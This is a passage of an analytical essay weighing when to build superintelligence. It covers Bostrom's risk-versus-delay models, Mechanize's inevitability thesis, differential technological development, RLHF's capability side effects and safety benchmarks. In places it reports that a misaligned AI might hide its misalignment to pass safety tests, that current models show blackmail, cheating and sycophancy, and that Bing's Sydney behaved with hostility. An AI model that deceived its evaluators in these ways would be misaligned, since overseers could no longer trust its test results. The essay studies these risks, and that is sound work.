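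A better life after the launch also shortens the wait, but only up to a point. Once that life is attractive enough, people mainly want the best chance of reaching it, and further improvements don't change which date gives them that chance. A big enough improvement can even reverse the effect of discounting, so that it favors an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life to start soon.

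Risk aversion favours caution. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. Bostrom represents this with a standard utility function in which extra years are worth less the more years a person already has. With the degree of risk aversion he takes from health economics, doubling a person's discounted, quality-adjusted years makes their life only about two thirds more valuable.

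Even with all these adjustments, the risk at the best launch date can be very high. If the starting risk is 20 percent or more and safety work removes 10 percent of it a year, launching then still has an 18 to 22 percent chance of killing everyone. If safety work removes half the risk each year, the chance is about 4 percent.

Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the exact numbers, and one assumption does seem to make the waits too short. The model uses a constant death rate that gives people an average of 40 remaining years, which means 2.5 percent of them, or about 200 million, die every year. In reality, about 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent, because most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. A short delay therefore causes about a third as many deaths as the model implies. Using 0.8 percent in the same calculation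 turns the eight-month wait in the table into roughly a decade. This overcorrects somewhat, since today's population will die at a faster rate as it ages, but the best wait in that case is probably several years.

One commenter worried that a delay would never end, because people who repeated the calculation next year would again decide to wait. This doesn't happen in the basic model, where someone who starts with a 50 percent risk and a 9.4-year wait has a 45 percent risk and 8.4 years left after one year. Bostrom sees a more realistic version of the worry, in which each new group of leaders might have its own reasons to put off the launch, since the people in charge are rarely very old or very sick.

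### The old, the sick and the poor

The best date differs from person to person. Someone who is 85 may not survive a ten-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for safer technology. People whose lives are miserable also have less to lose from taking the risk. Bostrom argues that prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, moves the best date earlier than the table suggests, but he does not estimate by how much.

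Although poor countries have younger populations, Bostrom points out that people there have fewer years left to live, on average, than people in rich countries. People with less time left have less reason to wait, so poorer people tend to have a stronger interest in building superintelligence sooner.

The argument reverses if a life of about seventy years is already complete and later years add little. On what Bostrom calls this "full cup" view, old people have little to gain from superintelligence and young people could lose most of a normal life, so the best date for building it is much later. Bostrom thinks people find the view plausible mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.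 This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but much weaker evidence of how anyone would value their seven-hundredth year, and the 1,400-year figure depends on years like that.

### Reaching AGI quickly, then pausing

So far the model assumes that developers could launch AGI today and that safety research advances at a steady rate. Bostrom's more elaborate version has two phases. In the first, AGI does not yet exist, and researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. The second begins when developers have a working AGI and lasts until they deploy it widely.

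Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest at the start of the second phase, because researchers can then examine the actual system, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own research. Later they run out of easy improvements. In most of the examples below, work removes risk at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first 0.3 years, then 25 percent for a year, 5 percent for five years and 2 percent from then on. The first 1.3 years remove nearly half the risk. The best pauses then look like this, with risk measured today and falling by 5 percent a year until AGI arrives:

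| Time until AGI | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | None | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

Many of the pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because Bostrom assumes that safety progress slows at those points. The case for a brief pause therefore depends on the assumption that most of the safety gains come early. Having the real system would plausibly help a great deal, but nobody knows whether it would stop helping after 16 months or 16 years.

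Bostrom also considers what people should do if they can shorten the first phase. Suppose AGI is five years away and the risk is 20 percent. The best plan is then to have AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years before deploying it. This result supports capability advances more directly than any other in the paper. On these numbers, work that brings AGI nearer does good despite the risk, because it lets the most productive safety research start sooner. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At a risk of 80 percent, the same calculation no longer favours an earlier launch.

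The second half of the advice is much harder to follow than the first. A company that hurries to AGI and then finds it can't stop has only made things more dangerous. Bostrom thinks a pause is relatively attractive when the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, but he says any lead is now a matter of months, which is shorter than many of the pauses in the table. He also lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire.

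The pause could also be dangerous because systems close to AGI might help people make biological weapons or set off a major war. If the ordinary death rate doubled once AGI was available, the best pause in the top row at 20 percent risk would shrink from 1.3 years to less than seven months.

### Safety tests during the pause

Nobody will know the true risk when AGI arrives, and a pause gives developers time to learn more about it. In another version of the model, Bostrom supposes that the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven levels from 1 to 99 percent. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20 percent risk passes four tests out of five, and one with a 95 percent risk passes one in twenty. Several passes in a row are good evidence against the highest risk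 levels, but the tests barely distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

Developers then need a policy of launching if the test results are good enough and otherwise continuing to work, instead of a fixed launch date. Testing can delay the launch or bring it forward. If AGI is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. In another scenario, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, because developers stop waiting once a system keeps passing. People do better on balance with testing in both scenarios.

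These results assume that a dangerous system fails tests more often than a safe one. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Haggstrom warns that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its misalignment, and that today's AI systems already show signs of the awareness needed to do so. A system that recognised the tests could pass all of them, and the policy would then favour launching a dangerous system early. Bostrom himself cautions that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

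### People and outcomes outside the model

Bostrom sets aside future generations and questions he calls "arcane", such as the moral status of digital minds, aliens, and whether we live in a simulation. He considers these questions important but hard to handle.

Leaving out future generations matters a great deal, because the best launch date is often only slightly better than much later ones. In the basic case, the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Launching at once gives people 1,120 more years on average, and waiting the recommended eight months gives 1,121. Waiting five years gives about 1,094 but cuts the risk to 12 percent. Someone who cared even a little about future people would surely choose the longer wait.

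One commenter rebuilt Bostrom's model to measure this. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations, the eight-month wait grows to 11 years. If they would give up half, every wait in Bostrom's main table becomes at least 28 years.

Another commenter doubted that people care this much about the distant future. People are having fewer children, and politicians mostly argue about the interests of those now living. In a survey by Schubert and colleagues, people who were asked about human extinction in the simplest way did not rate it as uniquely bad. Bostrom also thinks governments spend far more on current citizens than on future ones. But a person who gave up a tenth of 1,120 years would still have more than a thousand left, so the sacrifice may be smaller than it sounds. Most of the loss would fall on people who died during the wait.

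Jan Kulveit objected in the online discussion that living people also want things other than long and pleasant lives, such as for their children to be happy, for the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that people who would wait for their grandchildren's sake may also want to hurry for their parents' sake. He thought that AI could make the world easier to understand. He responded less fully to the concern about the world ending, which he said belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk.

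Haggstrom finds it shocking that the paper says nothing about consent, and thinks nobody should build superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees. One could reply that a majority vote to wait would also impose a risk on people who will die soon and would rather take the gamble. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that knowing the trade-offs helps no matter who decides. But the comparison with surgery is weakest on consent, because a heart patient chooses whether and when to have the operation, while superintelligence would expose a child and a dying 90-year-old to the same risk at the same time.

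Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of arguing for speed while leaving himself room to deny it by saying he only worked out what one moral view implies. Bostrom argues that ethics is complicated and that philosophers often make progress by studying one element at a time. His earlier papers studied the impersonal view in the same way. This is a good defence of the calculations but a weaker one of the abstract, which presents the surgery comparison as simply true.

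The 1,400 years are an average, and another commenter asked who would get them. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires did, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours. Less extreme inequality would not lower the threshold very much. If one person in ten received the full benefit and the rest got nothing, launching would still raise average life expectancy at any risk below 77 percent, but the other nine would be risking their lives for somebody else's benefit.

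Superintelligence could also lead to something worse than death. One commenter thought that a near miss at alignment might leave a few powerful people in permanent control of everyone else. Others replied that nobody would need human servants once machines did everything better. The first commenter answered that some people want dominance for its own sake. Even a moderate chance of an outcome worse than death would change the result. If the only bad outcome were 1,400 years of misery, it would be as bad as the good outcome is good. Launching would then beat never launching only if the chance of misery were below 49 percent.

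### Mechanize and the argument from inevitability

Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, are less cautious. Their start-up develops virtual work environments to automate jobs, and all three previously worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. Besiroglu told the New York Times that they want a fully automated economy and want to "make that happen as fast as possible" (quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge, *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job 'as Fast as Possible'*). According to Fortune, Holly Elmore, director of the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor.

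*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that people have very little control over which technologies appear, because inventions follow soon after their prerequisites and are often made independently more than once. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray submitted nearly identical telephone designs to the patent office on the same day. When Spanish soldiers reached Mexico in 1519, they found cities, taxes and a professional army in a society that had developed separately from theirs for more than 10,000 years.

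Barnett and colleagues argue that societies can restrict a technology only if they have a good substitute for it. Many countries can do without nuclear power because they have coal and gas, but nothing replaces nuclear weapons, so states kept building them. They expect AI that can do every job to be at least as hard to give up, and conclude that if some people decline to bring about full automation, others will do it. They favour hastening it because it could bring vast wealth and "medical cures that could dramatically extend the lifespans of billions of people alive today".

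Human cloning is an awkward case for them, since it has been possible for about a generation and nobody has developed it. They answer that cloning would take decades or longer to give anyone a competitive advantage. That may be right, but they also accept that governments can sometimes delay a technology, and most arguments for caution are arguments only for a delay. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago, a co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, rejects their determinism and argues that people can still choose to develop some technologies before others.

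The inevitability of automation does not show that speeding it up is good, either. If somebody will automate the economy anyway, Mechanize is making it happen a little sooner. Whether that saves lives or causes deaths depends on how dangerous the technology is.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu think the danger is much smaller than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they argue that the comparison between AI training and evolution fails. Evolution can shape a mind only through its genes, which hold none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, while developers can adjust every connection in an artificial network. They compare training to a human upbringing instead. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. They also think the misbehaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares cite as evidence of alien motives, such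 as blackmail and cheating, looks distinctly human.

They also expect developers to make AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing successive versions and fixing what goes wrong. This method made OpenAI's language models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They argue that there is no sharp line between AI that is too weak to resist its makers and AI that could kill everyone. Microsoft is already too powerful for anyone to shut down easily, but it can't take over the world. On this view, AI systems will pass through a similar middle stage, and people will have time to correct them.

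All this is a good reason to doubt that doom is nearly certain, but a weaker reason to think the risk is small. Human motives can still be dangerous in something much more powerful than a human, as the history of dictatorship suggests. Fixing problems version by version works only if people notice them and the gap between versions stays small, and faster progress could widen that gap. In *You Better Mechanize*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, concludes that the founders' decision makes sense given their beliefs, including that AGI is fairly far off and that going faster would not make its problems harder. Mowshowitz thinks those beliefs are wrong. If the case for speed depends on all of them, it is far from robust.

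### Benefits that don't need superintelligence

Most of the value in Bostrom's calculations comes from a cure for ageing, which does not exist yet. A capability advance can also do good well before anyone builds superintelligence, for example by helping scientists find new drugs. Such benefits support making that advance, but they give much less support to the case for building superintelligence soon, and can even weaken it.

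Bostrom expects AI that falls short of AGI to have little immediate effect on death rates, because most people die of age-related and other medical conditions, and new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. But if ordinary medicine or weaker AI began to lengthen lives substantially, or people had good reason to expect them to, people would have time to wait for a safer superintelligence. Bostrom says that if we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years' time, since fewer people would die during that wait than in ten years at present rates. In his two-phase model, if AGI were available now with an 80 percent risk, a fall in the death rate to that of healthy young adults would lengthen the best pause from 6.3 to 18 years.

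Several commenters thought Bostrom should have given this possibility more weight. One complained that he models the progress of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely medicine is to extend lives without superintelligence. Another mentioned cryonics, the freezing of people who have died in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would be a good way to lengthen the best timeline. He doubted that enough people would choose cryonics, and noted that longevity research has moved slowly, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He took that as another reason to hold any pause as late as possible. It is also a reason to direct AI at medicine now, which could save some of the people whose deaths count so heavily against waiting.

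## Advancing safety ahead of capabilities

Using AI for medicine before anyone builds superintelligence is a decision about the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) argued that people should make such decisions deliberately, and introduced the principle of differential technological development, which favours risk-reducing technologies over risk-increasing ones. Someone can accept this principle without taking a position on whether progress as a whole is too fast.

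Bostrom arrived at this policy because he doubted that bans would hold. If a technology is feasible and profitable, and needs no rare materials or enormous factories, someone will probably develop it. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal if the ban covers a self-replicating machine that could destroy the natural environment. Governments and funders can still influence how soon each technology arrives. Bostrom wanted them to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostic tests while delaying biological weapons, and to have defences against dangerous nanotechnology in place before many countries could attack with it.

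Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too easily. An imperfect ban can still be worth having, just as house locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Public opposition seems to have stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology without a ban, by making them too expensive to develop.

### Why the order matters

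Bostrom restated the principle in his 2014 book in reply to a common objection. When an official proposes cutting funds for a risky field, its researchers will say the cut is futile because somebody else will do the work. Bostrom accepts much of this, since he thinks people will eventually develop every generally useful technology, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. But he replies, in a passage quoted in the summary *Differential technological development*, that it also matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context.

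Suppose that an engineered disease becomes easy to make in 2040 and a vaccine against it becomes available in 2045. Both technologies arrive, as the conjecture predicts, but the world is exposed for five years. Bringing the vaccine forward or delaying the disease by five years would remove the exposure. Even if the founders of Mechanize are right that nobody can permanently prevent an important technology, changing when technologies arrive may be very beneficial.

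Bostrom noticed that scientists hardly ever use the futility argument, that foreign laboratories will make the same discoveries anyway, against an increase in their own funding. He suggests that this may be self-interest, though national interest could also explain it. An invention might bring a small benefit to the country that develops it and a larger harm to the whole world. If the harm will happen regardless, each country may as well collect the benefit. Bostrom parodies this reasoning with a scientist who announces that a device will soon destroy the world and adds, "Fortunately, we got the grant to build it!" The reasoning fails if the grant makes the device arrive sooner, because everyone then has less time to prepare.

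Deciding which technologies belong on which side is harder. In 2002 Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies most worth promoting. He thought people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it early would reduce other risks because it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive nanotechnology and adequate defences. By 2014 he had applied the same principle and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about speed. His Oxford talk shows that he wanted AI to arrive a little later than it would by default.

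Nielsen's objection to the 2002 argument is that superintelligence makes matters worse if it helps attackers more than defenders. Nielsen also suspects that people classify technologies by whichever danger is on their minds, which was often nanotechnology around 2002 and is now AI.

Other technologies are no easier to classify as defensive or dangerous. Many analysts thought that President Reagan's proposed missile shield, though it looked purely defensive, would make nuclear war more likely, because a country that no longer feared retaliation would be freer to strike first. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Nielsen adds that the effect of such a shield depends on whether it comes before or after many countries have long-range missiles. Some well-informed people told Nielsen that brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive, because they could help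 humans keep up with AI, while others said they are obviously dangerous, because governments and companies could use them to control people. A vaccine can also help an aggressor who withholds it from the other side.

Nielsen considers the category "defensive" useful for existing technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials, but much less reliable for predicting what a new line of research will do decades from now. Nielsen therefore suggests having several independent groups regularly assess each line of work. This is sensible, but it means that calling a technology "defensive" is a forecast of its effects that can be wrong.

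### Later versions of the idea

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who both worked at MIRI, extended the principle from inventions to ideas and called the result differential intellectual progress. They argued that a good outcome from superintelligence might also depend on solving problems in decision theory and the theory of value before anyone builds it. Applied to AI, their principle is that work on the scientific, philosophical and technical problems of safety should outpace work on capabilities, so that people know how to build a safe superhuman AI before they know how to build just any superhuman AI.

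Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies existential risk, proposes a still wider category, differential progress, which also covers changes that are not mainly intellectual, such as the spread of democracy to countries where the idea is already well known. The group points out that differential progress can make the world worse, for example by slowing a technology that carries a minuscule risk and would greatly improve people's lives. The group tentatively prefers speeding up protective work to obstructing dangerous work, partly because people resent losing funding or access to knowledge.

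Three kinds of technology can protect people from a dangerous one. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, as alignment methods modify an AI system. Defensive technologies protect people from it without changing it. For example, better computer security would protect a power grid from an AI that writes malicious software. Substitutes provide much the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal. A narrow system that can only design drugs might be a substitute for a general AI that could also design them. Defences and substitutes can reduce risk even if nobody solves alignment.

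Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, popularised a related programme called defensive acceleration in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. Buterin shares the accelerationists' enthusiasm for technology but wants to favour inventions that make it easier to defend than to attack, preferably without giving more power to a central authority. That preference would count against surveillance, which Bostrom recommended in 2002 as one of several risk-reducing technologies.

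The share of effort that developers must devote to safety, sometimes called the safety tax, may also change as AI improves. It could be fairly low for the first human-level systems, because they would struggle to gain power of their own while their developers controlled the data centres and watched for trouble. It could be low again for very advanced systems, once researchers understood how to build minds that reliably do useful and safe thinking. The tax would then be highest in between, for mildly or moderately superhuman systems.

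AI that automates research could raise this peak. Capability research has clear measures of success, such as test scores and speed, so developers may automate it before they can automate safety research. For a while, safety research would then move at human speed while capability research moved at machine speed. If so, a year gained for safety is worth most just before that period. However, this is a guess about technology that doesn't exist, and a sudden jump from ordinary AI to strong superintelligence would leave no middle period to prepare for.

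### When safety research widens the gap

Suppose researchers need 60 more months to solve alignment, but developers will have dangerously capable AI in 48. For 12 months, developers will have dangerous systems that nobody knows how to align. Two research teams now propose projects, and both describe their work as AI safety.

| | Safety work saved | Capability brought forward | Alignment solved in | Dangerous AI arrives in | Gap |
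|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No project | – | – | 60 months | 48 months | 12 months |
| Project A | 6 months | 2 months | 54 months | 46 months | 8 months |
| Project B | 2 months | 6 months | 58 months | 42 months | 16 months |

Project B makes progress on alignment but still leaves the world less safe. If a project saves *s* months of safety work and brings dangerous AI forward by *c* months, the 12-month gap becomes 12 − *s* + *c* months, so the project helps only if *s* is greater than *c*. Here *c* measures the capability externality, which is the capability progress that safety research causes as a by-product.

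Nobody knows *s* and *c* precisely. If *s* could plausibly be 3 to 9 months and *c* 1 to 4, the gap could be anywhere from 4 to 13 months. The project is then a reasonable bet, but it isn't robustly positive, because in the worst case it widens the gap. If *c* were at most 2 months, the worst case would be a gap of 11 months, and the project would be robustly positive. Choosing work with almost no use outside safety would be an easier way to make a project robust than hoping for a large *s*.

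The example leaves out at least two complications. First, researchers may learn more about alignment from more capable systems, so accelerating capabilities could also save some safety work. If each month of acceleration saved half a month of safety work, project B would save 5 months and leave a gap of 13, slightly worse than doing nothing. If each month saved more than a month of safety work, even a pure capability advance would narrow the gap. Second, project A doesn't close the gap. Shortening it from 12 months to 8 prevents a disaster only if developers could hold back for 8 months and would not have held back for 12.

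### Training on human feedback

The longest-running argument over *s* and *c* concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and training then rewards the first model for answers the second scores highly. Christiano began developing the method at OpenAI in 2017 as a step towards alignment. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, released in November 2022. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

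In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends work on RLHF, arguing that researchers can't make much progress on hard alignment problems until they have implemented the simple solutions and seen how they fail. Several more ambitious proposals use the same components as RLHF, including one in which AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He thinks safety research should usually have only a small effect on capabilities, because it is a small part of the work that advances AI and the people doing it aren't trying to speed AI up. His "wild guess" was that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

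Christiano also thought that avoiding the method could backfire, because people would underestimate what AI could do and progress would come more abruptly once they found out. This is an overhang, in which unused computing power or ideas allow a sudden jump in capability later. He expected the most useful safety work to happen when systems were close to being dangerous, so he preferred slower progress toward that point, even if it began earlier.

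In the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, one critic argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. The critic estimated that this led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was free and easy to talk to, and because few people had noticed how good language models already were. He believed OpenAI could have trained a similar chatbot by having it imitate well-written conversations.

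The two sides disagreed less than it had first seemed. The critic estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano accepted that figure and guessed that the increase would bring artificial general intelligence forward by a week or two, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. He estimated that cancelling the release of ChatGPT would have delayed it by one to four weeks. The critic thought the extra money would do perhaps three to five times as much harm per dollar as the average investment, because more of it would go to companies trying to build general intelligence.

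Microsoft soon released a Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that became notorious for hostile behaviour. The critic cited an outside guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that RLHF determined whether a company could sell its chatbot. If the guess was right, Sydney's behaviour is fairly good evidence against Christiano's view that imitation would have worked about as well. But Sydney is only one chatbot, and Microsoft could have made other mistakes in building it.

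Another commenter argued that the safety researchers' work on RLHF either made no difference, because other people would have developed it anyway, or did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano replied that most research matters because it makes something happen sooner, and that one has to weigh a harmful side effect against the benefits. He is right about this. Project A in the example above has a harmful side effect too.

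Nearly all the figures in the exchange are estimates of *c*. Christiano's numbers imply that *c* is at most about a month, so RLHF did good overall if it saved more than a month of alignment work. It could easily have saved that much if later methods for aligning much stronger systems build on it. It may have saved nothing if, as other critics feared, it mostly trains models to look well behaved and so hides the problems that researchers need to see. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF to study those problems. He also warned that progress on RLHF is not automatically progress on alignment, and thought each new project needed its own argument that it addresses an important failure.

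RLHF also illustrates Nielsen's point that markets fix safety problems best when customers can see them. After several early crashes of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft, because passengers could see the danger and choose another plane. Markets do much worse when harm is slow, hard to measure or falls on people who aren't customers. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to make a chatbot follow instructions, but much weaker ones to prevent a takeover that would harm everyone equally. A donor who wants a large *s* and a small *c* should therefore look for safety problems that customers don't notice.

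### What safety benchmarks measure

Critics of Christiano's work were arguing about one method, but Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked at the whole field in *Safetywashing*. They asked whether models that score well on safety tests are simply the more capable models. They defined safetywashing as presenting an ordinary capability gain as progress on safety.

The researchers gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The score is the weighted combination of test results on which the models differed most, and it accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between them. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and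 −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising superhuman AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
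| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

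About half of the safety tests largely tracked general capability, so a company could improve its results on them just by training a bigger model. More capable models did worse on several others, because they flattered users more and knew more that could help someone make a weapon.

Small changes in a safety test could determine whether it tracked capability. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it is 70 percent sure of are right 70 percent of the time. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, because it also rewards a model for answering correctly. Another measure, which isolates the error in the model's confidence, had a correlation of only 20.1 percent. Ren and colleagues concluded that people can't reliably tell by argument alone whether a safety test tracks capability, and recommended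 that every new one report its correlation with capability.

These correlations don't measure capability externalities. A high correlation shows that a property tends to improve as models get better, so *s* is probably small for research aimed at it, because the problem would have shrunk anyway. But that research may not make models more capable. A low or negative correlation shows that a problem will persist as models improve, which is a good reason to work on it, but a particular project could still have a large *c*.

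The data don't support the researchers' broader conclusion that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide for safety research. MT-Bench measures whether people like a chatbot's answers, but alignment theorists mostly worry about systems that give pleasing answers while pursuing other goals. The study is better evidence that safety researchers lacked good tests for the dangers they cared about most. It left out areas without established tests, including transparency, the study of how a model works inside. The models it covered, such as Llama-3 70B, were far weaker than the best models of 2026, and the correlations may well have changed since. The negative results are still hard to reconcile with the claim that safety and capability are the same, because if they were, every safety score would have risen with capability.

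### Publishing the safety work

Even if safety and capability work are separable in principle, an outsider may not be able to tell them apart in practice. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the nonprofit AI Futures Project (2026) expects most research inside AI companies to mix the two, and thinks a regulator would find it very difficult to classify a given experiment because the company knows far more about it. A rule requiring companies to use a quarter of their computing power for safety would give them an incentive to relabel ordinary research as safety work.

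The project proposes requiring publication instead. Companies would reserve a share of their computing power for safety research or donate it to outside safety nonprofits. By default, they would have to publish all results and code from work done with that share. A company that used it for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors, so it would have little reason to cheat. Auditors would only need to check that the company had published the work, not decide what counts as safety research.

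The reserved share would start at about 5 percent, which is low enough to do little damage even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Once the arrangement was producing safety research without too much capability progress, the share would rise to perhaps 25 percent. Companies could withhold some pre-approved code, such as code that reveals how they design their models, and their researchers could ask auditors for further exceptions. The auditors would see everything and make sure any capability progress became public.

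Requiring publication can also make safety research less useful. The most relevant experiments are often those on a company's newest models and methods, and a company that has to publish its code will prefer to experiment on older ones. More secrecy would reduce this problem but make it easier again to relabel capabilities research as safety research. The AI Futures Project is unsure where the balance lies. It sees private auditing as a competitive alternative. Auditors would read the work, confirm that it concerns safety and estimate how much it would improve the company's own models. This would protect secrets, but it would rely on auditors to make the judgments that publication was meant to avoid.

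Safety research would still advance capabilities as a by-product even if every company behaved honestly. In the project's model of its proposal, companies use 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers, 25 percent for published safety research and 5 percent for capability research. If the safety research advances capability as much as another 5 percent would, as the project assumes, the effective amount of capability research doubles. Companies would do less deliberate capability research under the proposal, and publication would remove their private reward for accidental advances, but it would also spread those advances to every other developer, including careless ones.

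That is a reason to begin with a small share and measure what happens, as the project suggests. It recommends that government and companies try a share of 5 to 20 percent now. The trial could produce a public record of a large body of safety research, which the argument over RLHF never had. Outsiders could search that record for both alignment results and capability gains.

### Capabilities that might pass the test

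Some capability advances might be robustly positive, even if some safety research is not. In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill applied differential development to AI's own abilities in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*. MacAskill objects that most plans for an international AI project would put all the most advanced AI development under the project's control, which would hold back the most helpful abilities along with the most dangerous.

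The ability MacAskill worries about most is AI research itself, including chip design, because AI that improves AI could make progress too fast for people to control. Only the international project would be allowed to train large models aimed at this ability, or at others that could cause a catastrophe, such as designing pathogens. Companies could go on developing generally beneficial AI, such as systems that screen for cancer. Governments would use grants, prizes and advance purchase commitments to encourage abilities that help people cope with rapid change:

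- forecasting, including which AI abilities will appear next
- analysing policies and their likely effects
- reasoning about new ethical questions, such as the status of digital minds
- finding agreements that leave companies or governments better off
- teaching decision-makers about new developments quickly.

MacAskill calls this set "artificial wisdom" and would like AI to become superhuman at such tasks, as it already is at chess, before it becomes superhuman at everything. A tool that finds agreements is unusual in that a country can benefit when its rival has it too. MacAskill concedes that a third party might retrain a permitted model to do forbidden things. A reader asked how anyone would draw a clear line around AI that can do AI research. The proposal, which MacAskill describes as work in progress, does not define one precisely. It relies on close oversight of the few companies that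 can afford such large training runs, and on penalties severe enough to keep them well away from the line.

Chess may be a misleading comparison because a chess program needs no knowledge of the world, while good forecasting or policy advice draws on almost everything people know. The easiest way to build a better forecaster might therefore be to train a more capable general model, which would advance general capabilities even if it were presented as safety work. How much a forecasting tool advances capabilities depends largely on how developers build it. Adapting an existing model to make careful forecasts adds little to what the most advanced AI can do, so its *c* is small, but training a stronger model in the hope that it will forecast better is much closer to project B.

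Computer security tools are less certain to improve safety than they may seem, because the skill that finds a flaw in a program helps both the people who repair it and the people who exploit it. Such a tool is more clearly protective if defenders get it first and can install repairs quickly. AI that does alignment research could save safety researchers more work than anything else on the list, but it needs many of the same skills a company uses to make AI more capable, such as writing code and running experiments on models. MacAskill's restriction on automating AI research could easily cover automated alignment research.

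The case for development is probably strongest for narrow tools that defend against disease. A system that detects new pathogens or speeds up vaccine design would be useful against both natural and engineered outbreaks, whether alignment turns out to be easy or hard. The main danger is that knowledge of how to stop a pathogen can help someone design a worse one, so developers would have to control access to the parts that design biological molecules. A detector that only recognises dangerous sequences avoids most of that danger and gives AI companies very little help in building a superintelligence.

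## The case for careful companies at the frontier, and for pacing it

Some people defend much larger capability advances on safety grounds. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, builds some of the world's most capable general AI systems, although its founders consider the technology dangerous. The company calls this "a calculated bet" in a statement quoted by Lawfare, a website about law and national security. It argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier, among those building the most capable systems.

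Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a fuller argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the chance of disaster from AI depends on what developers do, and objects to treating it as fixed. A developer's safeguards determine whether its model helps someone make a biological weapon, and whether people lose control of the model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, inspects it and holds it back if something looks wrong. Amodei thinks the risks can be "very small" with the right choices.

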